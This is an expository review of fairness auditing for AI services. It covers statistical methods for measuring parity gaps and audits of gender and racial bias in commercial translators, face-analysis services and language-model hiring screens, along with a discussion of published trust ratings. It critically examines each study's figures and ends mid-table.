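With more than two groups, the auditor usually wants the largest gap between any two of them, and chance inflates that measurement. If a service shortlists 30% of every group and the auditor queries 250 people from each of four groups, the largest of the six measured gaps will average about 0.06, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 even though the true gaps are zero.

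*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) uses *cross-group queries*. Each query contains one person from every group, and the answer gives only the differences between the service's decisions about them. For a man and a woman, the answer is 1 if the service shortlists only the man, −1 if it shortlists only the woman and 0 if it shortlists both or neither. The two people can differ in every respect, unlike in a paired-input test. The average answer still equals the parity gap however the auditor matches people up, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. The auditor keeps every pattern of differences that fits the answers so far, and skips any query that has the same answer under all of those patterns.

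Ajarra and Basu tested this on three datasets of criminal defendants (COMPAS), loan applicants (German Credit) and school pupils (Student). They compared it with estimating directly from random queries and with first reconstructing the whole model. After 1,000 queries, their method generally had a much smaller error than either, except when the reconstruction was exact and its error fell to almost zero. On COMPAS, their method also had a smaller error than an earlier active method by Yan and Zhang (0.00002 against 0.00005).

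The difference between those two errors is too small to matter to a customer. The pools were also small. German Credit has only 1,000 records, so an auditor with 1,000 ordinary queries could ask about every person in it and get the pool's gap exactly. The stronger arguments for cross-group queries are that they show where a gap is concentrated and can reveal less about the provider's model. In the pupil data, for example, the estimated gender gap was larger among pupils who had failed classes before. But cross-group queries protect the model only if the provider's interface returns just the differences between decisions, and an ordinary service returns each decision separately.

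### When the provider updates the service

An auditor's verdict rests on the assumption that customers get the service the auditor tested. Even an honest provider will eventually replace its model, so the auditor wants to know which replacements would not change the verdict.

Yan and Zhang require the new model to give the same answers as the old one on a set of test cases. The set has to be so large that any model matching all of it is almost identical to the old one, which rules out most useful updates. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) requires only that the parity gap stay the same. The provider names a family of possible replacements, such as all neural networks of a certain size. In *weak auditing*, the auditor finds one model in the family with the old model's gap, and in *strong auditing*, the auditor finds every such model.

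Estimating a gap can be easier than learning the model, because many patterns of decisions produce the same gap. If a service can approve or reject each of two women and one man, there are eight possible patterns but only five different gaps. When the service approves just one woman, the gap is the same whichever woman it is, and approving everybody gives the same gap as rejecting everybody. Ajarra and Basu use this kind of count to define a measure of complexity, the *SP dimension*. It is never larger than the usual measure of how hard a family of models is to learn, and the number of cases that weak auditing needs grows in proportion to it, apart from a logarithmic factor.

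The guarantees still require many labelled cases. For a family of 1,000 candidate models, the formula gives about 86,000 to estimate the gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the family is so flexible that it can produce any pattern of decisions on arbitrarily many cases, no number of labelled cases is enough. These are worst-case figures for guaranteeing estimates for many models in advance. Most auditors would do better to audit each new version after its release. This takes no more queries than auditing the old one, about 1,000 for a standard error of 0.03, however complicated the new model is.

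The experiments used 1,000 samples and a simple statistical model that the provider might replace with a neural network or a random forest. The error in the parity gap was 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the pupil data. The paper's text reports an error consistently below 0.005, which is inconsistent with those figures. An error of 0.023 is nearly half of a 0.05 tolerance, so it could change the verdict in a close case.

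A replacement model with the same gap might also differ from the original in ways a customer doesn't expect. This version of the gap measures only the size of the difference between groups, so a replacement that favours women by four points counts as equivalent to a model that favoured men by four. The new model could also select different people within each group, and its true-positive-rate gap could be much larger.

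When the estimated gap is close to the limit, an audit's verdict can change even if the model stays the same. *Same Model, Different People* compares audits of identical models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. Of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose 95% interval contained the limit of 0.05, six changed under at least one setting. None of the 43 verdicts whose interval excluded the limit changed. This pattern is what one would expect, but the exact proportions aren't reliable because the researchers made the comparison after seeing the results and many of the verdicts share records.

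### Pooling queries from several auditors

Sometimes no single auditor has a suitable pool. Hospitals hold patient records and employers hold applications, and neither can easily share them. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each organisation query the service with its own records and share only four counts: the number of people in each of the two groups and the number in each who received the positive output. The auditors then add up the counts and calculate one gap from the totals. They should not average their separate gaps, as this invented example of two employers using the same service shows.

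| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 0 |
| Employer B | 2 of 10 | 20 of 100 | 0 |
| Together | 62 of 110 | 26 of 110 | 0.33 |

The average of the gaps at the two employers is zero, but men have a 56% chance of being shortlisted and women a 24% chance, because most of the women applied to the employer where the service rejects nearly everyone. The overall gap correctly measures parity across all applicants. It would be misleading as evidence that the service treats men and women differently at either employer, so the auditors should also publish the counts for each employer.

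Biswas and colleagues showed how unreliable separate estimates of the gap can be by dividing a set of online comments among 20 simulated auditors. When the auditors had similar comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14. When their comments were very different, the span was 1.81 out of a possible 2, and many auditors got the direction of the gap wrong. Pooling depends on trust, since a participant who sends invented counts can shift the total.

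The researchers used six cases, with two openly available language models as the audited services.

| Model and output | Groups | Rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, comment is toxic | Mentions Christians / Muslims | 20.8% / 43.6% | −0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, comment is toxic | Mentions Christians / Jews | 20.8% / 39.8% | −0.190 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, comment is toxic | Mentions Black / white people | 47.6% / 53.7% | −0.060 |
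| Llama-3.1-8B, person is a nurse | Men / women | 2.8% / 30.0% | −0.272 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, person is a physician | Women / men | 42.3% / 57.1% | −0.148 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, person is a teacher | Men / women | 3.5% / 9.8% | −0.063 |

Biswas and colleagues call the first and fourth cases "very unfair", but the parity gap can't support so strong a claim. If a larger share of the women than of the men in the biographies are nurses, even a model that made no mistakes would have a parity gap. The true-positive-rate gap would be a better measure here, because the biographies come with each person's real occupation.

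For the large gaps, pooling helps by providing a more representative set of cases, not by adding queries. With 500 representative comments about Christians and 500 about Muslims, a single auditor would have a standard error of 0.029 and could easily detect a gap of 0.228. The gap of 0.060 is much harder to judge against the study's tolerance of 0.05. The pool has 9,385 comments that mention Black people and 16,926 that mention white people. Even if the auditors query all of them and treat them as a random sample of future comments, the 95% interval for the size of the gap runs from 0.047 to 0.073. The model exceeds the tolerance on this pool, but the auditors can't be confident that it will on future comments.

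## Audits of commercial translation, face analysis and language-model services

Since 2017, outside auditors have tested named products from Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, OpenAI and other companies. Some companies changed their products within months of an audit, so the older results describe services that are no longer sold. The audits also differ a lot in design, which explains many of their disagreements.

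### Translators and the masculine default

For *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb took 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics and put each into a short sentence, with a meaning such as "he or she is an engineer", in 12 languages that leave the person's gender open. In 2018, Google Translate's English output had a male pronoun in 58.9% of the sentences, a female one in 11.8% and a neutral one in 15.9%. The researchers couldn't extract a pronoun from the rest. Women's share of the same occupations averaged 35.9%.

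This comparison is slightly unfair to Google, because sentences with a neutral pronoun or no pronoun lower the female share. Among the sentences that came back with "he" or "she", 16.6% had "she", which is still less than half of women's share of the jobs.

The average also hides large differences between languages.

| Source language | "She" | "He" | Neutral | "She" as a share of "he" and "she" |
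|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 34.4% | 56.6% | 0% | 38% |
| Hungarian | 34.3% | 58.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Basque | 0.4% | 5.5% | 58.6% | 7% |
| Turkish | 2.7% | 62.8% | 18.7% | 4% |
| Malay | 3.8% | 88.4% | 0% | 4% |

An auditor who had tested only Finnish or Hungarian would have found about as many women in the output as in the US statistics. Google's translations could still be biased, because the total can match while individual jobs are wrong. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh compared Google's translations of Hungarian occupations with labour statistics and with a survey of which jobs Hungarians see as masculine or feminine. They found bias against both genders, but much more often against women.

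Prates and colleagues also tested 21 adjectives and reported that "shy" produced far more female pronouns than "guilty". The percentages imply about 11 translations per adjective, with four female pronouns for "shy" and none for "guilty". A difference that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so it is weak evidence. Farkas and Németh found that occupations affected the pronoun more than adjectives did.

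In December 2018, three months after the preprint appeared, Google started to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some queries. Its announcement cited no study, so outsiders cannot tell whether the audit prompted the change. The fix was narrow. More than two years later, Google Translate gave both French forms for "developer" but only the masculine one for "the developer".

That last example comes from *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, Kayser-Bril's experiment for AlgorithmWatch. Kayser-Bril translated the masculine and feminine forms of 11 occupations between German, French, Italian, Spanish and Polish. These languages usually mark gender on the name of the occupation, so a correct translation keeps the gender of the input, and the audit doesn't require labour statistics.

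Google got 182 of the 440 translations (41%) wrong, and the vast majority of the errors rendered a feminine input as masculine. If nine in ten errors were of this kind, Google mistranslated about three quarters of the 220 feminine inputs.

A Google spokesperson said the company often lacks enough translated text for a pair such as German and Italian, so the service translates through English, where most occupations have no gender. Google Translate was therefore a composite service, and its first stage discarded gender information that the second stage needed. Srivastava and Rossi's 2018 experiment had the same problem with Turkish, but the auditors had chosen that middle language themselves. Kayser-Bril could detect the errors from outside but needed Google to explain their cause.

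Single words are a hard test, and Kayser-Bril warns that Google may do better on longer texts, where nearby words can reveal the gender. *Good, but not always Fair* (Piazzolla, Savoldi and Bentivogli, 2023) tested this on sentences from TED talks. In November 2022, the researchers sent about 1,000 sentences per language pair to Google Translate, DeepL and ModernMT for translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian. They counted how often each service chose the correct gender for the marked words, using a human translation of each sentence as the reference.

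On average, the services got about 90% of masculine forms right. For feminine forms, the best result was about 66% and the worst was Google's 49% in Italian. These averages combine two very different situations.

When the English sentence contained a clue to gender, such as "she", the gap between masculine and feminine forms shrank to at most about 12 points, and DeepL had no gap in Spanish. Sentences in which speakers described themselves, such as "As a scientist, I have access to high-tech equipment", usually had no clue. In those sentences, Google chose the correct form for 9.2% of feminine words in Italian and 94.6% of masculine words in French. DeepL did somewhat better on feminine words, getting 20% to 37% right.

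Accuracy is a slightly misleading name for the second kind of score, because the correct gender couldn't be determined from the text, which was the translator's only input. With equal numbers of men's and women's words, the translator gets half of them right whichever form it defaults to, so changing the default only moves the errors from one group to the other. To reduce the number of errors, the service has to offer both forms, ask the user, or find wording that avoids the choice.

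The scoring didn't reward that last option. It covered only words that the service had translated with the expected word, which excluded 20% to 31% of the words, including nearly half the verbs. Many of the excluded verbs had been translated correctly in a form that doesn't show gender.

DeepL had the highest gender accuracy in all three languages, although Google's Spanish and French translations were closer to the human ones overall. A customer therefore can't use a general quality score to choose the translator that handles gender best.

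Gender clues in a sentence don't always prevent translation errors when they contradict a stereotype. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tested four commercial and two academic translators on sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where "her" refers to the doctor. All six were significantly prone to gender errors in each of eight target languages. In May 2023, Piazzolla and colleagues found that Google Translate still rendered "sexy dancer" as female in a sentence about a boy.

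### Translation by language models

Many customers now translate with a general-purpose language model. For *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) built 3,950 test cases in six languages without gendered pronouns, including Persian, Turkish and Indonesian, and had several systems translate them into English. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones.

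GPT-4 was correct in 36% of all cases and Google in 22%. About 40% of the cases have a logical answer. For example, if Isabella loves sports and Ali loves music, Isabella is presumably the one who wants to be a professional athlete. GPT-4 got 89% of these right and Google 55%. In the remaining cases the gender is open, and the dataset's correct translation uses "one", as in "One is helpful and kind", which few English speakers would write. The scores imply that GPT-4 was right in only about 1% of these cases, so its low total mostly reflects this convention.

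Zahraei and Emami then trained a small open translator on their examples, and it scored 87.6% on the test set. Much of that improvement must come from learning to write "one". The training also slightly lowered the translator's scores on ordinary text. The ratio of male to female pronouns is more informative, but it was measured on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Google Translate and three Basque services. The systems translated 1,827 template-based Basque sentences that mention occupations without showing gender into Spanish and French, which usually require a choice of gender. The researchers compared the results with July 2025 employment figures for the Basque Country.

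Every system favoured masculine forms. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, but the systems' average score implies that they used the masculine for this occupation in Spanish about 85% of the time. Nurse was the only occupation for which several models consistently used mostly feminine forms.

The researchers also measured how closely each system's share of feminine forms correlated with women's share of each occupation, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

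| System | Into Spanish | Into French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

GPT-5 followed the labour market most closely in Spanish, but this doesn't make it unbiased. A translator that halved women's share in every occupation would still have a correlation of 1 with the labour market. A customer who wants equal shares might see a high correlation as a fault, because it means the translator sorts jobs by gender much as the labour market does.

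The study's other measure divides the share of masculine forms by men's share of the occupation and subtracts 1. Housekeeper scores 23.4 in Spanish, while a job that is half male could never score above 1, even if the translator always used the masculine form. The occupations listed as worst are therefore largely those with few men.

### Face analysis before and after publication

Face analysis services guess attributes such as gender from a photograph. In April and May 2017, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. The researchers divided this scale into lighter and darker, and labelled each person as male or female based on name, title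 and appearance.

| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The baseline for these error rates is that they should be equally low for everyone. The paper defines an error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" labels that were wrong. But its figures are consistent only if the rate is the share of women (or men) whom the service misclassified, which is also the more natural reading.

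Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people and accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. The usual test sets would have hidden much of this. In one of them, Adience, 86% of the people had lighter skin. With its error rates for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people each unchanged, Microsoft's overall error on a set with that mix would be about 2.4% instead of 6.3%.

Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't change one attribute of a portrait and leave the rest alone, as an auditor can with a CV. The darker-skinned people came mostly from African parliaments, whose portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both darker- and lighter-skinned people. The services misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women, much as before, and at most 4% of the lighter-skinned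 women.

This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, although the South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. A service with no errors on 27 people could still have a true error rate of 10%. Buolamwini and Gebru also accept that skin colour may not be the whole cause, because it may correlate with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

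For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the services again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The largest drop must belong to Face++ or IBM, because Microsoft's rate started at only 20.8%. That drop left an error rate of about 4%.

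Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit hadn't named. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, close to the named companies' error rates in the first audit. This suggests that public naming led those companies to improve, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Amazon and Kairos have no earlier measurement and may have been improving too. The portraits were also available for download by then, so the named companies could have adjusted their services to this particular test.

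*My Kind of Woman* (2024), a later test of Amazon's service, Rekognition, reports a positive predictive value of 100% for women labelled attractive and 88.96% for women labelled unattractive. Black people were less disadvantaged, but results were noticeably worse for Asian women labelled unattractive. Rekognition was still more robust than the other two systems tested, InsightFace and DeepFace. The images and the measure differ from those of 2018, so we can't tell from these figures how far Amazon's 31.4% has fallen. They do show that an auditor who checks only gender and skin colour can miss an 11-point gap between women labelled attractive and those labelled unattractive.

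### Names on résumés

Language models can screen job applicants, and auditors check them with paired-input tests that change the applicant's name, much as economists test human employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers prompted fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview.

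Only pairs with different answers are informative. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, advanced only the White candidate in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. *McNemar's test* checks whether such a split could be chance. If *b* and *c* are the two counts, the statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

which is about 186 here, far above the usual threshold of 3.84.

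None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, two of them only weakly, and four showed no significant gap. The results for gender were similar. The table gives the race and gender gaps for five of the models, and a positive figure means the model favoured White or male candidates.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
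| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The largest gaps were 3.01 points in favour of Black names, from Llama-3.1-8B, and 5.80 points in favour of women, from Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed the models past neutrality and then, in the newest ones, back towards it. This explanation fits OpenAI's models, but the researchers didn't test it, and only one model represents the starting point. The newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also mostly the smaller, cheaper ones in their families.

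As with the sentiment scorers, a small average gap can hide many individual changes. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. The 3-point gap implies that it advanced only the Black candidate in about 2,180 of these pairs and only the White candidate in about 1,460, so about four-fifths of the differences cancelled out. Some of the differences may have little to do with race, since replacing one White name with another might also change an answer. Pairs with two White names would have been a useful control.

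### Higher callbacks, lower salaries

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a disadvantage for women in language models, including some newer than GPT-3.5. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They gave every version to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and models from DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in that of a senior human resources expert. Each model's output included an estimate of the candidate's salary.

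The male versions received higher estimates on average from every model in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

Besides the name, the versions differed in pronouns, in titles such as "Mr." or "Mrs.", and in descriptions that fit a stereotype, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers tested the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models in the recruiter role, but for only one in the expert role. Where these three cues had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

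An employer who reads only the headline figure would therefore overestimate the effect of a name. If "empathetic" lowers a salary estimate, that is still a problem, because people describe women that way more often, but removing names from applications wouldn't solve it.

The two studies also tested different outputs, since a callback is a decision while a salary estimate could be a forecast. Women earn less than men on average in many labour markets, so a model that accurately predicts pay might give a lower figure for the same résumé under a woman's name. As with baseline distributions, there is a choice between describing the world and setting a standard. If an employer uses the estimate to make an offer, the forecast becomes a decision, and its accuracy no longer justifies the lower figure.

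Other audits point in several directions, as Keita and colleagues describe in their review of the field:

- An and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured White over Hispanic applicants in emails about hiring decisions. Acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the prompt.
- An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. It gave higher scores to women and lower ones to Black men, so an audit of race or gender alone would have missed part of the pattern.
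- Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025) compared three tasks. Bias was most pronounced in advice on salary negotiation and negligible in answers to benchmark questions.
- Salinas and colleagues (2024) found less favourable advice for people whose names suggested that they were women or belonged to a minority.
- Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the hiring scenario included realistic context. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

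These results are compatible if the effect of a name depends on the task and the prompt, and there is direct evidence that it does. In Keita and colleagues' smaller experiment, changing only the role reduced the number of models with a detectable effect from three to one. The last study on the list is the most worrying for an auditor, because a test with a short artificial prompt could have shown no bias in a model that discriminates in realistic use. It also gives reason to doubt that the small gaps in Gao and colleagues' audit, which used a brief instruction and required a one-word answer, will stay small in a real hiring system.

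Earlier studies that found no bias need the same scrutiny. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues that detected no bias by race or gender, but object that its candidates also differed in education, experience and skills, which makes the effect of race hard to isolate.

None of these audits tested a finished hiring product. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large US companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. An audit of a general language model can't settle such a case, because the provider of a hiring tool may add its own instructions, data and filters to the model.

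### Templates, edited texts and real cases

Template sentences make it easy to change one attribute, but only if the language allows it. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examines a test of gender bias in translation into Icelandic, where pairs of translations should differ only in the gender of an occupation and the words that agree with it. Some of the feminine forms in the test don't exist. In one pair, the two words are identical except that the second has "(fem.)" after it. Masculine agreement with a masculine noun is also correct in Icelandic when the person is a woman, so a translator that prefers the masculine version in such a test may be following the grammar rather than showing bias.

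Spanish has a milder form of this problem. Kayser-Bril objects that Google translated a German phrase for male and female historians as "cuatro historiadores". The masculine plural is the ordinary Spanish way to refer to a mixed group, so the translation is grammatical but loses the explicit mention of women. An auditor should report such cases separately from translations that turn one woman into a man.

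Making résumés more realistic can reintroduce other differences between them. Keita and colleagues signalled candidates' backgrounds through clubs and languages as well as names, as people do on real résumés. In a check of these cues, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost perfectly. They identified the White version as White only 8% of the time, and mostly classified its background as unclear. Comparing a Black version with a White one is therefore closer to comparing a stated identity with an unstated one. Some of the affiliations could also count as relevant experience.

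A good compromise is to start from real text and change only the attribute being tested. Murillo and colleagues wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, mostly from news, travel and children's texts, and compared the quality of the Basque translations. They made 60 comparisons across 15 systems, two source languages and two quality measures. Five were significant at the 5% level, three favouring masculine sentences and two favouring feminine ones. Chance alone would produce about three significant results.

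The same researchers had found a masculine preference in every system when translating from Basque. Basque has no grammatical gender, so a system translating into it rarely has to choose one. Both results are correct, and customers need the one for the direction they translate in.

The most durable finding in this work is that systems default to the masculine when translating ambiguous text. Google Translate did so in 2018, all three commercial services did in 2022, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did in the 2026 study, on both templates and real speech. The audits used different languages, sentences and measures, so the size of the effect can't be compared between them, and they don't show whether Google Translate has become better or worse since 2018.

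Other findings are clearly out of date. The error rates in the *Gender Shades* table no longer held by August 2018, and GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names poorly predicts how its successors behave. The evidence in both cases comes from running the same inputs on old and new systems, which auditors have rarely done with translation services. An auditor who repeats an old test should add new inputs of the same kind, in case the provider has corrected the service only on the published ones.

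## Published ratings and whether they help people choose

The startup that needs a translation service won't read a full audit of every candidate. Srivastava and Rossi suggest listing each service's rating in the online catalogues that developers already use to find services. These listings help only if developers understand the ratings and make better choices because of them.

### Labels for food, cars and AI

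Srivastava and colleagues compare AI ratings to nutrition labels and to fuel-economy ratings for cars. A shopper can't test a cereal for sugar and a driver can't easily measure a car's fuel consumption before buying it, so both rely on a published figure. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of adults read the label when buying packaged food, and more than 60% of consumers used its sugar information. This shows that people consult labels, but not that they buy healthier food as a result.

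Manufacturers produce both of these labels themselves, whereas an independent tester would rate the AI services. The tester has less reason to flatter the product, but the provider has no duty to display the result. A company is unlikely to put a BS rating for its translation service on its own website, so the catalogue has to show it. A food company also knows when it changes a recipe, but an independent tester has to keep checking the service for changes.

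A food label also gives an amount, such as 12 grams of sugar per serving, and lets the shopper decide whether that is too much, while a BS rating gives only a verdict. The nearest thing to an amount for a translator would be a figure such as "changes 12 in 100 women to men in texts about jobs". Srivastava and colleagues leave open what the labels should say, but they worry that having only the labels "biased" and "unbiased" would leave the ratings of too many services undecided.

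### Showing bias beside accuracy

*VEGA* (Bernagozzi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) presents an interactive tool for exploring the gender bias of AI translation services together with their accuracy. Users can compare the services' trust ratings in several visual forms.

Showing bias ratings alongside accuracy makes sense because the translator that handles gender best isn't always the most accurate overall, as with DeepL and Google on the TED talks. A bias rating alone can also make a useless service look good, since a translator that guesses every gender at random can earn a UCS rating.

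The researchers also studied how users perceive trust in translators when they see such ratings. Srivastava and colleagues, two of whom worked on VEGA, report that the bias ratings were useful, but people can find a rating useful without choosing a better translator because of it.

### Chatbot ratings that depend on the user

*Personalized Chatbot Trustworthiness Ratings* (Srivastava, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) combines four issues into one rating: biased language, abusive language, leaks of users' information and overly complex conversation. An automatic checker scores each issue from 0 to 1, and the score is then classed as low, medium or high risk. The overall rating depends on how the user ranks the issues.

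In the simplest version, the risk level of the user's top issue gets three points, that of the second issue gets two, that of the third gets one and that of the last gets none. The level with the most points becomes the overall rating, and the higher risk is used if there is a tie. For example, a human resources chatbot had a low risk for bias and abuse, medium for complexity and high for leaks. A privacy-oriented user ranks the issues as leaks, abuse, bias and complexity. "High" and "low" then get three points each, so the rating is high. A fairness-oriented user ranks them as bias, complexity, abuse and leaks. "Low" then gets four points and "medium" two, so the rating is low.

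The researchers applied the method to four sets of conversations and four user profiles.

| Conversations | Risk of bias / abuse / complexity / leaks | Style-oriented user | Fairness-oriented user | Privacy-oriented user | Abuse-oriented user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu technical support | low / low / medium / medium | low | low | medium | low |
| Insurance questions | low / low / high / low | medium | low | low | low |
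| Human resources | low / low / medium / high | low | low | high | low |
| Restaurant booking | low / low / medium / high | medium | low | high | low |

Personal weights are a good idea, because a bank's customer and a child's parent have different worries. But giving the lowest-ranked issue no weight can hide a serious risk. Three of the four profiles rank leaks last, even though leaks were the most common top concern (43%) among the 51 survey respondents. For each profile, more than half of the respondents agreed that the ranking was sensible, but the survey didn't test whether the ratings helped anyone choose a chatbot.

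The ratings are hard to rely on. The human resources and restaurant conversations have the same four risk levels, yet a style-oriented user gets "low" for one and "medium" for the other. The counting rule would rate both "medium". A weighted average of the underlying scores, with about 70% of the weight on the top issue, reproduces the whole table, so the researchers may have used something like that instead.

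The leak score may even be backwards. For three of the datasets, the researchers planted ten secrets in the data, trained a small dialogue model on it and counted the rounds of training before the model reproduced the secrets with more than 50% accuracy. They assigned the highest risk to datasets that took more than 30 rounds and the lowest to those that took up to 15. The Ubuntu conversations involved too many speakers for this test, so the researchers assumed a medium risk. A model that needs longer to learn a secret seems less likely to leak it, so the score may have led the privacy-oriented user to the wrong chatbot.

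"Bias" here also has the unusual meaning of slanted or opinionated language, which the checker learned to recognise from news articles. It gave the maximum score to "Mint seems better", a remark about a version of Linux. A customer concerned about gender bias would learn little from these scores. The Ubuntu and insurance conversations were between people, so those two rows don't describe a chatbot.

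### Whether ratings made comparison easier

In *On Creating a Causally Grounded Usable Rating Method for Assessing the Robustness*, Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested their ratings on 26 people from universities and companies. The participants compared six systems that forecast share prices. In the fairness task, a system was fair if its errors were similar for technology and pharmaceutical companies. In the two robustness tasks, the researchers had replaced one price in every 80 with zero or with half its value, and a system was robust if its forecasts changed little.

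For each task, participants first ranked the systems using graphs of the errors, with their means and standard deviations, and rated the difficulty from 1 (hardest) to 5 (easiest). Then they saw the researchers' ranking, which came from the causal ratings, and rated how difficult it was to compare the systems with its help.

| Task | Average with graphs | Average with ranking | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
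| Fairness | 2.54 | 2.92 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Robustness, price set to zero | 2.70 | 3.23 | 0.53 | 0.030 |
| Robustness, price halved | 2.65 | 3.07 | 0.42 | 0.059 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a 10% significance level and conclude that the rankings made it easier to compare robustness but not fairness. The evidence for both claims is thin. The p-values appear to be one-sided, testing only for improvement. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the strongest result, so none of the three results would be significant at the usual 5% level.

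The three gains are also too similar to show that rankings help more with robustness than with fairness. The fairness result may reflect low statistical power. With answers this variable, a study would need about 150 people for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.38 in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

Everyone saw the graphs first, so some of the gain could come from practice. The averages with the ranking were only about 3 out of 5, which is surprising because reading an order off a list should take almost no effort. Perhaps some participants didn't trust the ranking or tried to check it against the graphs.

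The researchers also measured how well the participants' own rankings matched the published ones, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders. It was 0.73 for fairness and 0.91 for the prices set to zero, but only 0.14 for the halved prices. The researchers suggest that a halved price is harder to notice than a zero. If so, the rating was most informative where people disagreed with it. But the rating could also have been wrong, and the study has no independent answer to check it against.

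The halved prices also show why ease is a poor measure of success. Participants found the comparison somewhat easier with a ranking that barely resembled their own, and an incorrect ranking could have the same effect. A better experiment would give ratings to a random half of the participants, then ask everyone to choose a system for a stated purpose. The researchers would need to know the best choice for that purpose.

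Lakkaraju describes a newer study in which 30 developers judged three chatbot pipelines. Two used a rule-based chatbot, and one of these paraphrased the question first. The third used a language model and a summariser. Developers saw sample answers alongside automated ratings for correctness, fairness and efficiency. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed with the correctness and fairness ratings, and leaned towards agreeing with the efficiency ratings. They did rate the language-model pipeline as less fair than the other two.

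Lakkaraju concludes that the method helps users identify and build efficient chatbots. The study can't show this because every developer saw the ratings, so there was no comparison group. The fairness panel showed only three versions of an answer, each for a different user name, which is too few to reveal a bias unless it is large or very consistent.

### What biased translations cost the user

A buyer might find a rating easier to use if it measured the extra work a service's bias causes. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) asked 88 people to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Most were professional translators, and 14 were high-school students. For each sentence, one person made the references to people feminine and another made them masculine, and everyone did some of each.

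The table gives the total editing time for each set of 250 sentences. The English made the gender clear in the first set but left it ambiguous in the others.

| Editors and sentences | Feminine (hours:minutes) | Masculine (hours:minutes) | Sentences edited, feminine / masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
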